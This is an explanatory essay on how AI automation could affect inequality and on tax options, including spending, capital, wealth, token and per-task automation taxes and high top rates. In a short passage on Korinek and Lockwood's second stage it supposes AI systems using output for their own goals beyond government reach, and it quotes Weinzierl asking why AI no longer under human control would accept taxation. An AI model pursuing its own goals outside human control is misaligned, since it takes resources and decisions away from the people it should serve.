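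Auten and Splinter have a stronger case about the 1980s. When the top income tax rate was 91 per cent, and later 70 per cent, rich people had good reason to leave profits inside companies, where they did not appear on personal returns. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top personal rate to 28 per cent, below the corporate rate of 34 per cent, and many firms changed their legal form so that profits went straight to their owners' returns. A third of the rise since 1962 in the top 1 per cent's share of reported income came in the years around that reform. Some of that rise was therefore existing income that had moved onto personal returns. A future rise in top rates could likewise make inequality seem to fall because the rich reported less income on their returns.

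Retained profits are hard to assign to individuals because companies do not publish a full list of their owners. Auten and Splinter mostly use dividends to assign them, which misses the founders of companies that pay none. Piketty and colleagues estimate that the profits attributable to Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg in 2019 came to about 16 billion dollars, of which the dividend method assigns them almost nothing.

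National income excludes unrealised capital gains, such as a rise in the price of shares that the owner has not sold, except to the extent that they reflect retained profits. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2024), in *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States*, find that gains averaged 20 per cent of national income over two decades and that 45 per cent of them went to the top 1 per cent. Counting these gains as income raises that group's share from 18 to 21 per cent. Splinter objects that gains come from volatile asset prices, not from current production, and that counting them brings future income forward.

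Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and pays 5 a year, and investors then learn that it will pay 10 a year. If they still want a 5 per cent return, the price rises to 200. The owner is 100 dollars richer at once, but the economy will produce the extra profit only over many years. Counting both the gain and the later dividends in full would count the same money twice. Splinter's objection is sound for a study of who receives this year's output. But if investors expected full automation, share prices could rise long before the profits arrived, and for a while capital gains would be the main sign of who was going to benefit.

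Measured inequality also depends on how economists count public services. Suppose the government in the three-person economy spends its 60 of tax revenue on schools and clinics instead of cash payments. If economists count only cash, the Gini stays at 0.367. If they value the services at 20 per person, it falls to 0.257. An assessment that counts only cash would therefore favour a UBI over free housing or health care that cost the same, even if people valued them equally. Auten and Splinter divide half of public services equally and half in proportion to income, which would give a Gini of 0.312 here. Piketty and colleagues assign them all in proportion to income, which has the same effect on the Gini as leaving them out. Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe, in *Measuring Income Inequality*, think a reasonable answer may lie between these two methods. Schooling reaches people fairly equally, but nobody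 knows how to divide the benefit of defence.

Gale and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence still points to rising inequality. In The Economist's *Why economists are at war over inequality*, Kopczuk describes the rival estimates as "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be". The choice of estimate affects how large a policy's benefits look. A 30 per cent tax on all income, with the revenue shared equally, would lower the top 1 per cent's share by 5.4 percentage points using Piketty and colleagues' 2019 figure and by 3.8 using Auten and Splinter's.

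Automation would increase the uncertainty. Most labour income appears on tax returns but most capital and business income does not, so as labour's share of national income fell, economists would have to estimate more of the total. Piketty and colleagues call for a register that links every business to its ultimate owners. Researchers in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden already have such records.

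### Comparing a package with what would have happened without it

A package reduces inequality if inequality is lower than it would have been without the package. Economists call the situation without the package the counterfactual. Comparing inequality before and after the package can give the wrong answer. In the ten-person economy, the Gini is 0.24 today and 0.48 after automation. If the government then taxes all income at 30 per cent and pays the revenue back equally, the Gini is 0.336. That is 40 per cent higher than today, but 30 per cent lower than it would have been without the package.

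This has already happened on a small scale. Auten and Splinter's 2025 update, *Income Inequality in the United States: Extensions and Updates*, finds that pandemic relief payments offset the whole increase in inequality across the population. Someone who compared 2019 with the pandemic years would have seen little change and might have concluded that the payments did nothing. After-tax inequality rose after the payments ended.

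A before-and-after comparison can also make an ineffective package look successful. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise and later fall by itself under partial automation, so if a government adopted a package at the peak, inequality would decline afterwards even if the package had no effect. Under full automation inequality stays high, so an effective package could look like a failure. Since nobody knows which scenario is coming, an assessment needs a separate counterfactual for each. Each counterfactual should keep today's taxes and benefits, because pensions and unemployment insurance would continue if a new package never passed.

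The counterfactual must include output as well as shares of income. Suppose that without the package, automation would double total income to 200 and each of the nine would get 9.33. With the package, owners invest less and total income reaches only 180, but each of the nine gets 11.28. They would be better off with the package unless it reduced output by more than about a quarter. Someone who expected a larger loss of output could oppose the package for the sake of the nine.

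### When everyone is richer, and when only incomes are equal

Suppose automation doubles total income and takes the three people from 20, 50 and 130 to 30, 80 and 290. Everyone is richer, but the Gini rises from 0.367 to 0.433. Suppose a policy would instead keep the Gini at 0.367 but hold total income to 240, giving the three 24, 60 and 156. Compared with no policy, it would reduce inequality by every relative measure but leave all three with less money. Anyone who cares mainly about the poorest should therefore look at their actual income as well as the Gini.

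Yet the poorest person may have reason to prefer the policy, because it would have kept their share of total income at 10 per cent, while automation without it reduced that share to 7.5 per cent. For goods that machines cannot make more of, such as land in a popular city, a person's share of income matters more than the amount, because richer buyers bid up the price. Auten and Splinter find a mild version of this case in the United States, where the after-tax income of the poorer half rose by two-thirds in real terms between 1979 and 2019, while their share of after-tax income fell by 3.1 percentage points.

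Equal incomes can also hide a large difference in power. Growiec and colleagues consider a fully automated economy in which the government taxes capital income at close to 100 per cent and shares it equally. Everyone has the same income, as they would if they owned the machines equally, but a few people still own them all. Wealth statistics might not show this either, because shares would be worth little beyond their votes if almost all the dividends went in tax. Economists would have to measure control directly, for example by the top 1 per cent's share of voting rights.

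*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. With a UBI, people influence companies only through the governments they elect. A state fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital (UBC), which gives everyone an equal ownership stake that they usually cannot sell, citizens have those rights themselves. Trammell and Ho doubt that a UBI would inevitably collapse without such control. Like Bruenig, they note that rich countries already support many people who do not work. But those countries still depend on the work of most of their voters, which they would not do in a fully automated economy.

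## What to tax when wages shrink

All of these packages need money that does not come from wages. Governments could tax what people spend, what their capital earns, what they own, or the use of AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare these options in a two-stage model. In the first stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing spending in the first stage and capital in the second.

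### The ceiling on wage taxes

In the model, owners of capital receive a fraction α of output and workers receive the rest, 1 − α. A higher tax rate on wages raises more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours. The parameter ε measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay per hour. If ε is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in that pay reduces hours worked by about 5 per cent.

Call the tax rate τ. Hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. With a fixed stock of capital, output is proportional to hours^(1 − α). The government collects τ times the workers' share of output, so its revenue is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue peaks when:

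τ = 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

At that rate, revenue as a share of output is:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Capital share (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that the tax can raise, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

All American taxes together raise about 25 per cent of output. By this formula, no wage tax could raise that much once the capital share passed about 71 per cent. Over a longer period, the maximum revenue from a wage tax would be even lower, because businesses need less equipment when people work less.

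Revenue could still match today's in dollars. If the economy grew fivefold, 9.5 per cent of it would be slightly more than 46 per cent of today's economy. But nurses and teachers would probably expect their pay to rise with everyone else's income, so public services would cost more.

### Why spending comes first

Suppose the government introduces a 25 per cent tax on everything people buy. Someone with 100 dollars can now buy goods worth 80. A 20 per cent tax on their wages plus a one-time 20 per cent tax on their existing savings would have the same effect. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in general, a spending tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate τ ÷ (1 + τ). A spending tax therefore taxes owners of capital even when nobody earns wages.

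A spending tax does not change the reward for saving. If someone's 100 dollars buys goods worth 80 after the tax, investing the money for a year at 5 per cent lets them buy goods worth 84, which is 5 per cent more. A 40 per cent tax on capital income would cut their return from 5 to 3 per cent, so they could buy 1.9 per cent less after one year than without that tax, and 44 per cent less after 30 years. A tax on the normal return, the minimum that investors need, therefore works like a spending tax whose rate rises the longer people wait to spend.

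Korinek and Lockwood use this to show that a government can always improve on a policy that taxes the normal return. The government abolishes that tax and raises the tax on spending until owners lose as much of their existing wealth as the old tax would have cost them. It then cuts the tax on wages so that an hour of work buys as much as before, and adjusts the equal payment it makes to every household. Everyone can still afford what they used to buy, and savers now earn the full return, so some people gain and nobody loses.

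If nobody earned wages, a spending tax could in theory make consumption almost equal. Suppose one person can afford to spend 90 a year and another 10. A 100 per cent tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, lets them consume 70 and 30. A 900 per cent tax, which takes 90 cents of every dollar spent, tax included, lets them consume 54 and 46. Total consumption stays at 100 in the model because there is no work to discourage and the tax doesn't change the reward for investing.

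Rates like that are far from anything governments now charge. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a spending tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all current US taxes, compared with 31 per cent for a flat tax on personal income. Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School thinks the change would be manageable. He points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that most rich countries already tax spending through a value-added tax, and that American tax breaks for saving already make the income tax resemble a spending tax for most households.

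### When a tax on capital makes sense after all

The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning power never changes. Someone who expects a better job in ten years but cannot borrow has no savings, so they pay the higher spending tax now and gain nothing from a better return on capital. Relaxing such assumptions can change the answer a great deal. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) describes a model by Kina and colleagues in which people cannot fully insure against unpredictable wages, and the best tax rate on capital income is 60 per cent.

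Taxes on spending also have practical limits. At 900 per cent, a restaurant meal that costs 20 dollars to provide would sell for 200, and many people would cook at home or pay the chef in secret. Korinek and Lockwood find that once the government cannot raise the spending tax further, it should tax capital income too. Even a small tax on capital income redistributes money, and it barely changes how much people save. The best rate is higher if the tax authority cannot separate the normal return on investment from rents, such as those from land, because taxing rents does not discourage investment.

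A spending tax also redistributes wealth only if it is unexpected. If the government announced it years in advance, wealth owners could spend heavily before it started. An unexpected tax would also fall on pensioners, who would be taxed for spending savings on which they had already paid income tax, although the equal payment would compensate those with modest savings.

### Taxing capital whose owners do not spend

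Someone who owns 100 billion dollars, spends 10 million a year and reinvests the rest would pay almost no spending tax for decades. Korinek and Lockwood study the extreme case of this problem in their second stage, where an AI system owns all the capital and uses part of the output for its own goals. They say the same analysis applies if a few people own the AI industry and already have nearly everything they want to buy.

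They compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree. Each year, capital K produces AK, which includes the capital left over after wear and tear. The AI system uses a fraction 1 − γ for itself, beyond the government's reach, and γAK remains. The government takes a share τ of that for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

consumption this year = τγAK

capital next year = (1 − τ)γAK

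A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax in every later year. Suppose people value consumption a year from now at β times the same consumption today, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. Adding up well-being over all future years, the part that depends on the tax rate is:

ln τ + (β ÷ (1 − β)) × ln(1 − τ)

This is highest when τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4 per cent. The best rate does not depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

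The rate applies to the whole stock of capital as well as its income, so the tax resembles an annual wealth tax. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year, a 4 per cent rate takes about a quarter of the growth. If people are half as willing to postpone consumption in return for more of it later, the best rate in the same example rises to 11 per cent, which takes more than 60 per cent of the growth.

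According to Korinek and Lockwood, a harvesting tax could use the corporate income tax system, but it would need a different base. Companies can now deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment. A harvesting tax would have to include that return.

Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much in the second stage. He asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them. If people remain in control, he sees less difficulty in taxing capital, because most countries already do. He thinks they accept some loss of investment because taxing wealthy owners helps persuade everyone else that the economic system is legitimate, and he expects that motive to be stronger when AI has made its owners enormously rich.

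### The case for taxing fortunes directly

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a different conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. They start from Piketty's claim that fortunes tend to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it. As the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. They argue that this correction disappears once robots can do the work.

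If everyone then saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect the coefficient to keep rising instead, because some investors earn higher returns than others. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Private companies, in which most people cannot invest, have also grown from 8 to 19 per cent of US corporate capital since 2000.

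Small differences in growth rates can concentrate ownership over time. Suppose two families each own half of a country's capital, and one fortune grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent. After a century, the first family owns 87 per cent. This cannot happen in Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, because everyone is equally patient and earns the same return. A constant spending tax would equalise what the families consume, but it would leave both growth rates unchanged, so the first family would still end up controlling most of the economy. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to share consumption or to limit concentrated ownership.

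A government that decided to tax capital would also have to choose between taxing wealth and taxing the income from it. At a 5 per cent return, a 2 per cent wealth tax and a 40 per cent income tax take the same amount. At other returns, they take different amounts. Suppose two people each own a million dollars, and one earns 2 per cent and the other 10 per cent. The wealth tax takes 20,000 dollars from both, which is everything the first earned and a fifth of what the second earned. The income tax takes 8,000 from the first and 40,000 from the second.

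Bastani and Waldenström argue that capital taxes are useful partly because people earn very different returns on their savings, which a tax on wages cannot correct. This is a reason to tax income from capital rather than wealth, as is Trammell and Patel's worry that the rich have access to better investments. The main advantage of a wealth tax is that it also reaches owners who arrange to receive little taxable income.

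In 2024, Bastani and Waldenström saw no need to shift taxes from labour to capital. They found that labour's share of income, measured after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, had been fairly stable in most rich countries since 1995, with the United States an exception. They would deal with concentrated industries through competition policy and encourage wider share ownership.

### Who bears a tax on capital

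The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objects that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as the economy still needed them. His argument depends on savers insisting on a minimum return. If a tax pushes their return below that minimum, they invest less until it recovers, and workers end up with less equipment.

Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60. Capital of 400 earns 10 per cent a year before wear and tear. Wear and tear takes 6 points, and the remaining 4 are the least that savers will accept. The government then taxes that net return at 30 per cent. In the first year the machines already exist, so owners pay the whole tax of 4.8 and wages stay at 60. But savers keep only 2.8 per cent, so they stop replacing some of the machines that wear out. As capital becomes scarcer, each remaining machine earns more, until savers again keep 4 per cent after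 tax.

By then, under the production function that Korinek and Lockwood use, capital has fallen to 307, output to 90 and wages to 54. The tax raises 5.3. Workers gain from the tax at first, but even if the government gave them all of this revenue, they would now have 59.3, which is less than before the tax.

The losses grow as capital becomes more important. In the same calculation with a capital share of 90 per cent, output eventually falls by three-quarters and wages drop from 10 to 2.4, although the adjustment takes much longer. When capital is the only input, a tax lowers the growth rate permanently. With a 10 per cent return and Korinek and Lockwood's assumptions about saving, a 30 per cent tax cuts annual growth from 5.6 to 2.7 per cent, so after 30 years the economy is less than half the size it would have been.

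But in that last case, people without capital have no wages to lose, and they are better off with a share of a smaller economy than with no redistribution. Albrecht's objection is strongest when machines do most of the work but most people still live on wages. He thinks an economy could stay in that position for a long time, or for good. The labour share reaches zero only if human work becomes worthless at every task or capital keeps accumulating without limit. He doubts the second, because fast progress makes last year's chips obsolete, and investors need a higher return to cover that loss.

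*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* supports a similar order of events. In its model, workers who could vote on taxes would prefer lower taxes on capital during the transition, but would eventually tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income. The gain to workers is small, equivalent to 0.7 per cent more consumption.

These calculations probably overstate how much workers would lose from taxing AI profits. They assume that all capital income is a normal return and that savers will supply any amount of capital at a 4 per cent return. If shortages of chips or electricity limit how much anyone can build, or if part of the profit is rent, owners bear more of the tax. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that owners of capital bear three-quarters of today's corporate tax and workers a quarter. If only one country taxed capital,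 however, companies and owners might move away.

### Taxes on robots, compute and tokens

Some proposals would tax particular machines. Most research on robot taxes is about whether they can reduce pay gaps between workers. The government cannot tell who could learn a better-paid job, so it has to redistribute through an income tax, which discourages work. If it taxes robots instead, firms keep more routine workers, whose wages rise relative to those of other workers.

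In a 2022 paper covered by Bastani and Waldenström's survey of this research, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that the United States should tax robots until today's routine workers, who cannot change occupation, have retired, and then set the rate to zero. Costinot and Werning estimated that a small robot tax would help, but only slightly if the government had already set income taxes well. In Thuemmel's model, it is best to subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap.

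Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find a similar reversal for AI. While office workers earn a premium over manual workers, AI narrows the gap and the government should subsidise it. When office workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should tax AI.

All these results assume that there are wages to equalise, so they have little bearing on an economy where labour's share of income is close to zero. Robot taxes would also be hard to enforce. Bastani and Waldenström conclude that they are not a plausible part of a good tax system in the near future, because officials would have to distinguish between similar technologies. For example, a warehouse robot and a conveyor belt with a camera may do the same job.

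A tax on compute, the hardware that runs AI, is a tax on capital. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore leave it mainly for the second stage, but they would tax chipmakers' monopoly profits at any time because they treat them as rents. They are more favourable to a token tax, which charges for the use of AI, if it applies only to consumers. Suppose an airline can answer a customer's call with AI for 1 dollar or with a person for 1.05 dollars. If a 10 per cent token tax on businesses raises the cost of AI to 1.10 dollars, the airline chooses the person. Each call then costs 5 cents more to answer, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the price of the ticket would raise money without affecting how the airline handles its calls.

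Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax of this kind. The AI provider would add a percentage of the tokens' price to the customer's bill, and business use would be exempt. Providers might under-report their sales, so the cloud companies that run the models would check token counts from the outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. These checks would not easily cover people who run a model on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues list as an open problem.

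They also want countries to collect the tax where people use AI, not where companies host it. That would give poorer countries some revenue from AI they import, which taxes on profits often fail to do.

Irwin and colleagues describe the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which would stop the tax system favouring machines over people. But because businesses are exempt, a company that replaced its staff with AI would pay no token tax, and the tax would fall mainly on people who use chatbots at home. It would raise revenue like an ordinary sales tax, but on a much narrower base. Casar's bill would tax the AI company, so whether it would distort business decisions depends on how much of the tax business customers end up paying.

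### A tax on each automated task

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) defend taxing business use of automation. They argue that firms automate more than is good even for their own shareholders. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less at other companies too, so each company ignores most of the damage it causes.

In the model, several identical firms decide what fraction of their tasks to automate. Suppose a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by 35. The cost of integrating AI rises steadily as firms move on to less suitable tasks, reaching 100 for the last one.

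If the firms could agree on a common rate, they would stop where the integration cost reached 35 (70 − 35) and automate 35 per cent of tasks. But with seven firms, each one loses only 5 in sales when it automates a task, so it continues until the integration cost reaches 65 and automates 65 per cent. Compared with no automation, profit per task rises by 6.1 at the lower rate and by only 1.6 at the higher one. Workers' income falls by 24.5 per cent at the lower rate and 45.5 per cent at the higher one. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales either way.

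The remedy in the model is a tax of 30 on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities by the harm they do to others. Each firm then stops automating at 35 per cent. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision, because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profit makes the most money with the same number of robots as a firm that keeps all of it. A basic income doesn't change it either, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. Retraining and wage insurance help by replacing more of the lost income, and giving workers shares in their companies helps a little.

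The claim about profits is consistent with the earlier argument about capital only because firms in the model can deduct every cost, so the tax falls entirely on rents. An ordinary capital income tax also takes part of the normal return and would discourage investment in AI. The trap also depends on where owners spend their money. In the basic model they buy nothing from the industry, and the problem shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some of their profits on its products.

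The trap can also disappear as AI improves. If AI cost nothing in the example and the integration cost never rose above 60, automating the last task would save 100 and cost the industry 95. Firms would then automate everything even if they could agree on a common rate of automation, so the tax would no longer correct a mistake that hurt their owners. Workers would still lose their wages, and the reason to tax automation would then be to support them. The tax is therefore better suited to partial automation than to an economy that machines already run.

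Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts that the trap is real but rejects the conclusion about basic income. In *Economists Just “Proved” UBI Can’t Stop AI Layoffs* (2026), he objects that the model treats basic income as a fixed sum that changes nobody's behaviour, so it could not have produced any other result. He argues that people with a secure income could retrain, wait for a better job or start a business. Displaced workers would then recover a larger share of their lost income, which does shrink the trap. Recipients might also pay more for things made by people.

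Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their result does not cover every kind of basic income, so Santens is right that the abstract overstates it. But his alternative needs evidence. If everyone receives 30, a worker who loses a wage of 100 falls from 130 to 30, the same loss as without the basic income. A basic income shrinks the trap only if it leads people to better-paid work, and some might use it to work less. Under full automation, there would be no better-paid work to find.

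Santens also disagrees about what the tax is for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to limit automation to the level that is best for firms collectively, while he wants it to go as fast as is safe, with the proceeds shared. In September he proposed a compromise in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026), under which companies would avoid the tax if they shared their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to the workers they displaced. Lower prices would be the hardest of these to check, because the tax authority would have to decide whether a company would have cut them anyway.

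## Very high top marginal tax rates

Whatever tax base a government chooses, it must also decide how steeply rates should rise at the top. Piketty proposes taxing the very largest incomes at 90 per cent, and the United States had a top rate of 91 per cent for most of the 1950s. Economists usually judge such rates by the revenue they raise. Beyond some point a higher rate raises less, because rich people work less or report less of their income. Nearly all the research on these responses concerns people with high pay, so some of it does not apply to people who are rich because they own machines.

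### The rate that raises the most money

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, derive the revenue-maximising rate from two numbers. One describes how top incomes are spread out. In 2007 an American needed about 400,000 dollars to be in the top 1 per cent of taxpayers, and the average income in that group was about 1.2 million. If the top rate starts at 400,000 dollars, the average member pays it on 800,000. Diamond and Saez define a as:

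a = average income of the group ÷ (average income − threshold) = 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5

A low value of *a* means that much of the income goes to people far above the threshold, a pattern economists call a thick top tail. In American data, *a* stays close to 1.5 for every threshold above 300,000 dollars. Even for the 400 highest incomes of 2007, which started at 139 million dollars, it was 1.67.

The other number is the elasticity of taxable income, e, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep of their next dollar after tax rises by 1 per cent. If the tax rate rises from 50 to 51 per cent, people keep 49 cents of that dollar instead of 50, which is 2 per cent less. If e is 0.25, their reported income falls by 0.5 per cent.

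Suppose the government raises the top rate from 50 to 51 per cent. It gains 1 per cent of 800,000 dollars, or 8,000, from the average top taxpayer. But that person's income falls by 0.5 per cent of 1.2 million, or 6,000 dollars, and the government loses half of that in tax. It is still 5,000 dollars ahead. At a rate of 73 per cent people keep only 27 cents, so another point cuts what they keep by 3.7 per cent. Income now falls by about 11,000 dollars, and the lost tax of 8,000 cancels the gain. In general, with a tax rate of τ, gain and loss are equal when:

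average income − threshold = e × average income × τ ÷ (1 − τ)

Dividing both sides by average income and rearranging gives:

τ = 1 ÷ (1 + a × e)

If the Pareto parameter for top incomes (a) is 1.5 and the elasticity of taxable income (e) is 0.25, the revenue-maximising top tax rate is 1 ÷ (1 + a × e) = 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 73 per cent. At any higher rate, the government could collect more by cutting the tax, so even people who care nothing for the rich should want a lower rate.

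The formula gives no weight to what the rich lose. Diamond and Saez defend this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. An extra dollar is then worth only 3.9 per cent as much to someone with the average income of the top 1 per cent as to a median family, and counting it would lower the best rate by about one percentage point. This argument will not persuade people who think that high earners are entitled to most of what they earn, even if the money would be worth more to others.

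The 73 per cent also covers every tax on the next dollar of income, including state income taxes, sales taxes and the payroll tax for Medicare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that such estimates do not refer to the federal income tax rate. When Diamond and Saez wrote, the combined top rate was 42.5 per cent and the federal income tax rate was 35 per cent. By their method, a combined rate of 73 per cent means a federal income tax rate of about 68 per cent.

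### Working less, avoiding tax and bargaining less

The same fall in reported income can have different causes, and the cause affects the best tax rate. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) splits e into three parts. The first, e₁, measures real effort, where people work less and so the economy produces less. The second, e₂, measures avoidance, where people produce as much as before but take the income in a form taxed at a lower rate. The third, e₃, measures bargaining for higher pay.

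Avoidance costs the government less than it seems to. An executive who swaps 100 dollars of salary for 100 dollars of capital gains taxed at 20 per cent still pays 20 dollars. The government could also stop the swap by taxing both the same way.

The case for very high top tax rates is stronger if high earners can raise their pay by bargaining, without producing more. Suppose a chief executive persuades the board to pay an extra million dollars, although the company produces nothing more. The million comes from shareholders or other employees. At a top rate of 90 per cent, the executive would keep only 100,000 dollars of it and so has less reason to push for the raise. If the tax discourages the raise, the money stays with other people and the economy produces just as much.

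If t is the tax rate on sheltered income, the best top rate becomes:

τ = (1 + t × a × e₂ + a × e₃) ÷ (1 + a × e)

Piketty and colleagues apply it to several cases with a at 1.5:

| Reason for the response | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| Effort and avoidance, with sheltered income taxed at 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 62% |
| The same after the government closes most loopholes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 71% |
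| Effort and bargaining | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 83% |

The last rate is 1.45 ÷ 1.75. The first case has the same total elasticity, 0.5, but a rate of 57 per cent, so the whole difference comes from how much of the response is bargaining.

Piketty and colleagues prefer the 83 per cent case and offer three kinds of evidence for it. First, across 18 rich countries since 1960, the top 1 per cent's share of income generally rose most where governments cut top rates most. Those countries did not grow faster, though they should have if top earners had been working harder. Second, American chief executives' pay rises when their whole industry does well, even though they did not cause the boom. This reward for luck was larger after 1986, when top rates were below 40 per cent. In that period, a 1 per cent rise in a company's market value raised the chief executive's pay by 0.37 per cent, but a 1 per cent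 rise that came from luck raised it by 0.95 per cent. Third, in a comparison of 14 countries in 2006, chief executives earned more where top rates were lower, even when their companies were similar and performed equally well. The difference was larger at badly governed companies.

This evidence makes bargaining plausible but does not show who lost the money that top earners gained. Top rates and top income shares were almost unrelated across countries in the early 1960s, and Japan cut its top rate about as much as the United States did, but its top income share rose only modestly. Causation could also run the other way, if rich people gained enough political influence to get their taxes cut. Piketty and colleagues acknowledge that their split of the elasticity is not sharply identified. The 83 per cent figure therefore depends on bargaining explaining most of the response, which nobody has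 established.

Their model also allows for the opposite case, in which companies pay top earners less than they contribute. Other people then lose when those earners work less, so the best top rate is lower than the standard formula implies.

### What happened when governments changed top rates

Most credible estimates of e lie between 0.12 and 0.40. With a at 1.5, the revenue-maximising rate is about 85 per cent at the low end of that range and 63 per cent at the high end.

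The first estimates of the elasticity were much higher. Martin Feldstein's 1995 study followed American taxpayers through the Tax Reform Act of 1986 and compared groups whose tax rates had fallen by different amounts. It found elasticities between 1 and 3, which would put the best top rate between 18 and 40 per cent. But the top group contained only 57 tax returns, and top incomes were already rising for other reasons, which made the tax cuts look more effective than they were.

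In 2002, Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez studied a larger set of American tax returns from 1979 to 1990. They compared each taxpayer's income three years apart, using changes in both state and federal taxes. For people with incomes above 100,000 dollars, the elasticity was 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions, so most of the response came from claiming more deductions. Diamond and Saez calculate that the best top rate is 54 per cent under the first figure and 80 per cent under the second. A government that abolished most deductions could therefore charge a much higher rate.

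Much of the remaining response comes from people changing when they take their income. Investors rushed to sell assets in 1986, before the tax on capital gains rose, and executives cashed in stock options in 1992, before the top income tax rate rose in 1993. A study that compares the year before a tax rise with the year after it will count this shift as a large fall in income, although the government taxed the money a year earlier.

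Studies have found that tax rates have little effect on how hard high earners work. Robert Moffitt and Mark Wilhelm found in household survey data from 1983 and 1989 that high earners' incomes rose sharply after the 1986 tax reform but their working hours did not change. Hours are an imperfect measure of effort, since a surgeon or founder can work harder without working longer.

Henrik Kleven and Esben Schultz studied every taxpayer in Denmark through two decades of reforms. The reforms raised rates in some tax brackets and lowered them in others, which made it easier to separate the effect of tax from other changes in incomes. The elasticities of taxable income were small, in a country with high taxes and few ways of avoiding them. They were two to three times larger for the top fifth of taxpayers than for the bottom fifth. They were also larger for income from capital than for income from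 work, a difference that matters more for a heavily automated economy.

These studies cover only a few years after each reform. They would miss people who chose a different career or decided not to start a business because of high taxes. No convincing estimate of such long-run effects exists.

### The American rate of 91 per cent

From 1954 to 1963 the 91 per cent rate applied to taxable income above 200,000 dollars for a single person and 400,000 for a married couple. The couple's threshold is worth nearly 5 million dollars today. At most a few thousand households had incomes that high, out of more than 50 million that filed tax returns each year.

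Rates were also high below the top bracket. A married couple with taxable income of 100,000 dollars, more than a million in today's money, faced a marginal rate of 75 per cent. They owed 53,640 dollars, an average rate of 54 per cent. Taxpayers paid a smaller share of their total income, because deductions reduced taxable income and the tax on long-term capital gains was at most about 25 per cent for most of the decade.

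By 1970 the top rate was about 70 per cent. The richest 1 per cent of taxpayers paid an average of 25.7 per cent of their income in federal income tax that year, according to Diamond and Saez. By 2007 the top rate had halved to 35 per cent, but the average had fallen only to 22.4 per cent. These averages leave out the corporate income tax. Companies paid 52 per cent on their profits for most of the 1950s, and shareholders bore part of that.

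The 91 per cent rate therefore raised little money directly. It may have done more to prevent very large incomes. The top 1 per cent received about 8 per cent of American income in the early 1960s and about 18 per cent in the late 2000s. Between 1933 and 1973, when top rates were mostly high, the incomes of the other 99 per cent grew faster than they have since.

Tax avoidance explains some of the low top income share, since rich people left profits inside their companies. Piketty and colleagues think avoidance explains little of the long-run change, because the top share rose just as much when they included capital gains from selling shares. But these figures leave out the gains of the many owners who never sold. Economic growth also slowed in many countries in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to tax, so the American record alone cannot show that high rates helped everyone else.

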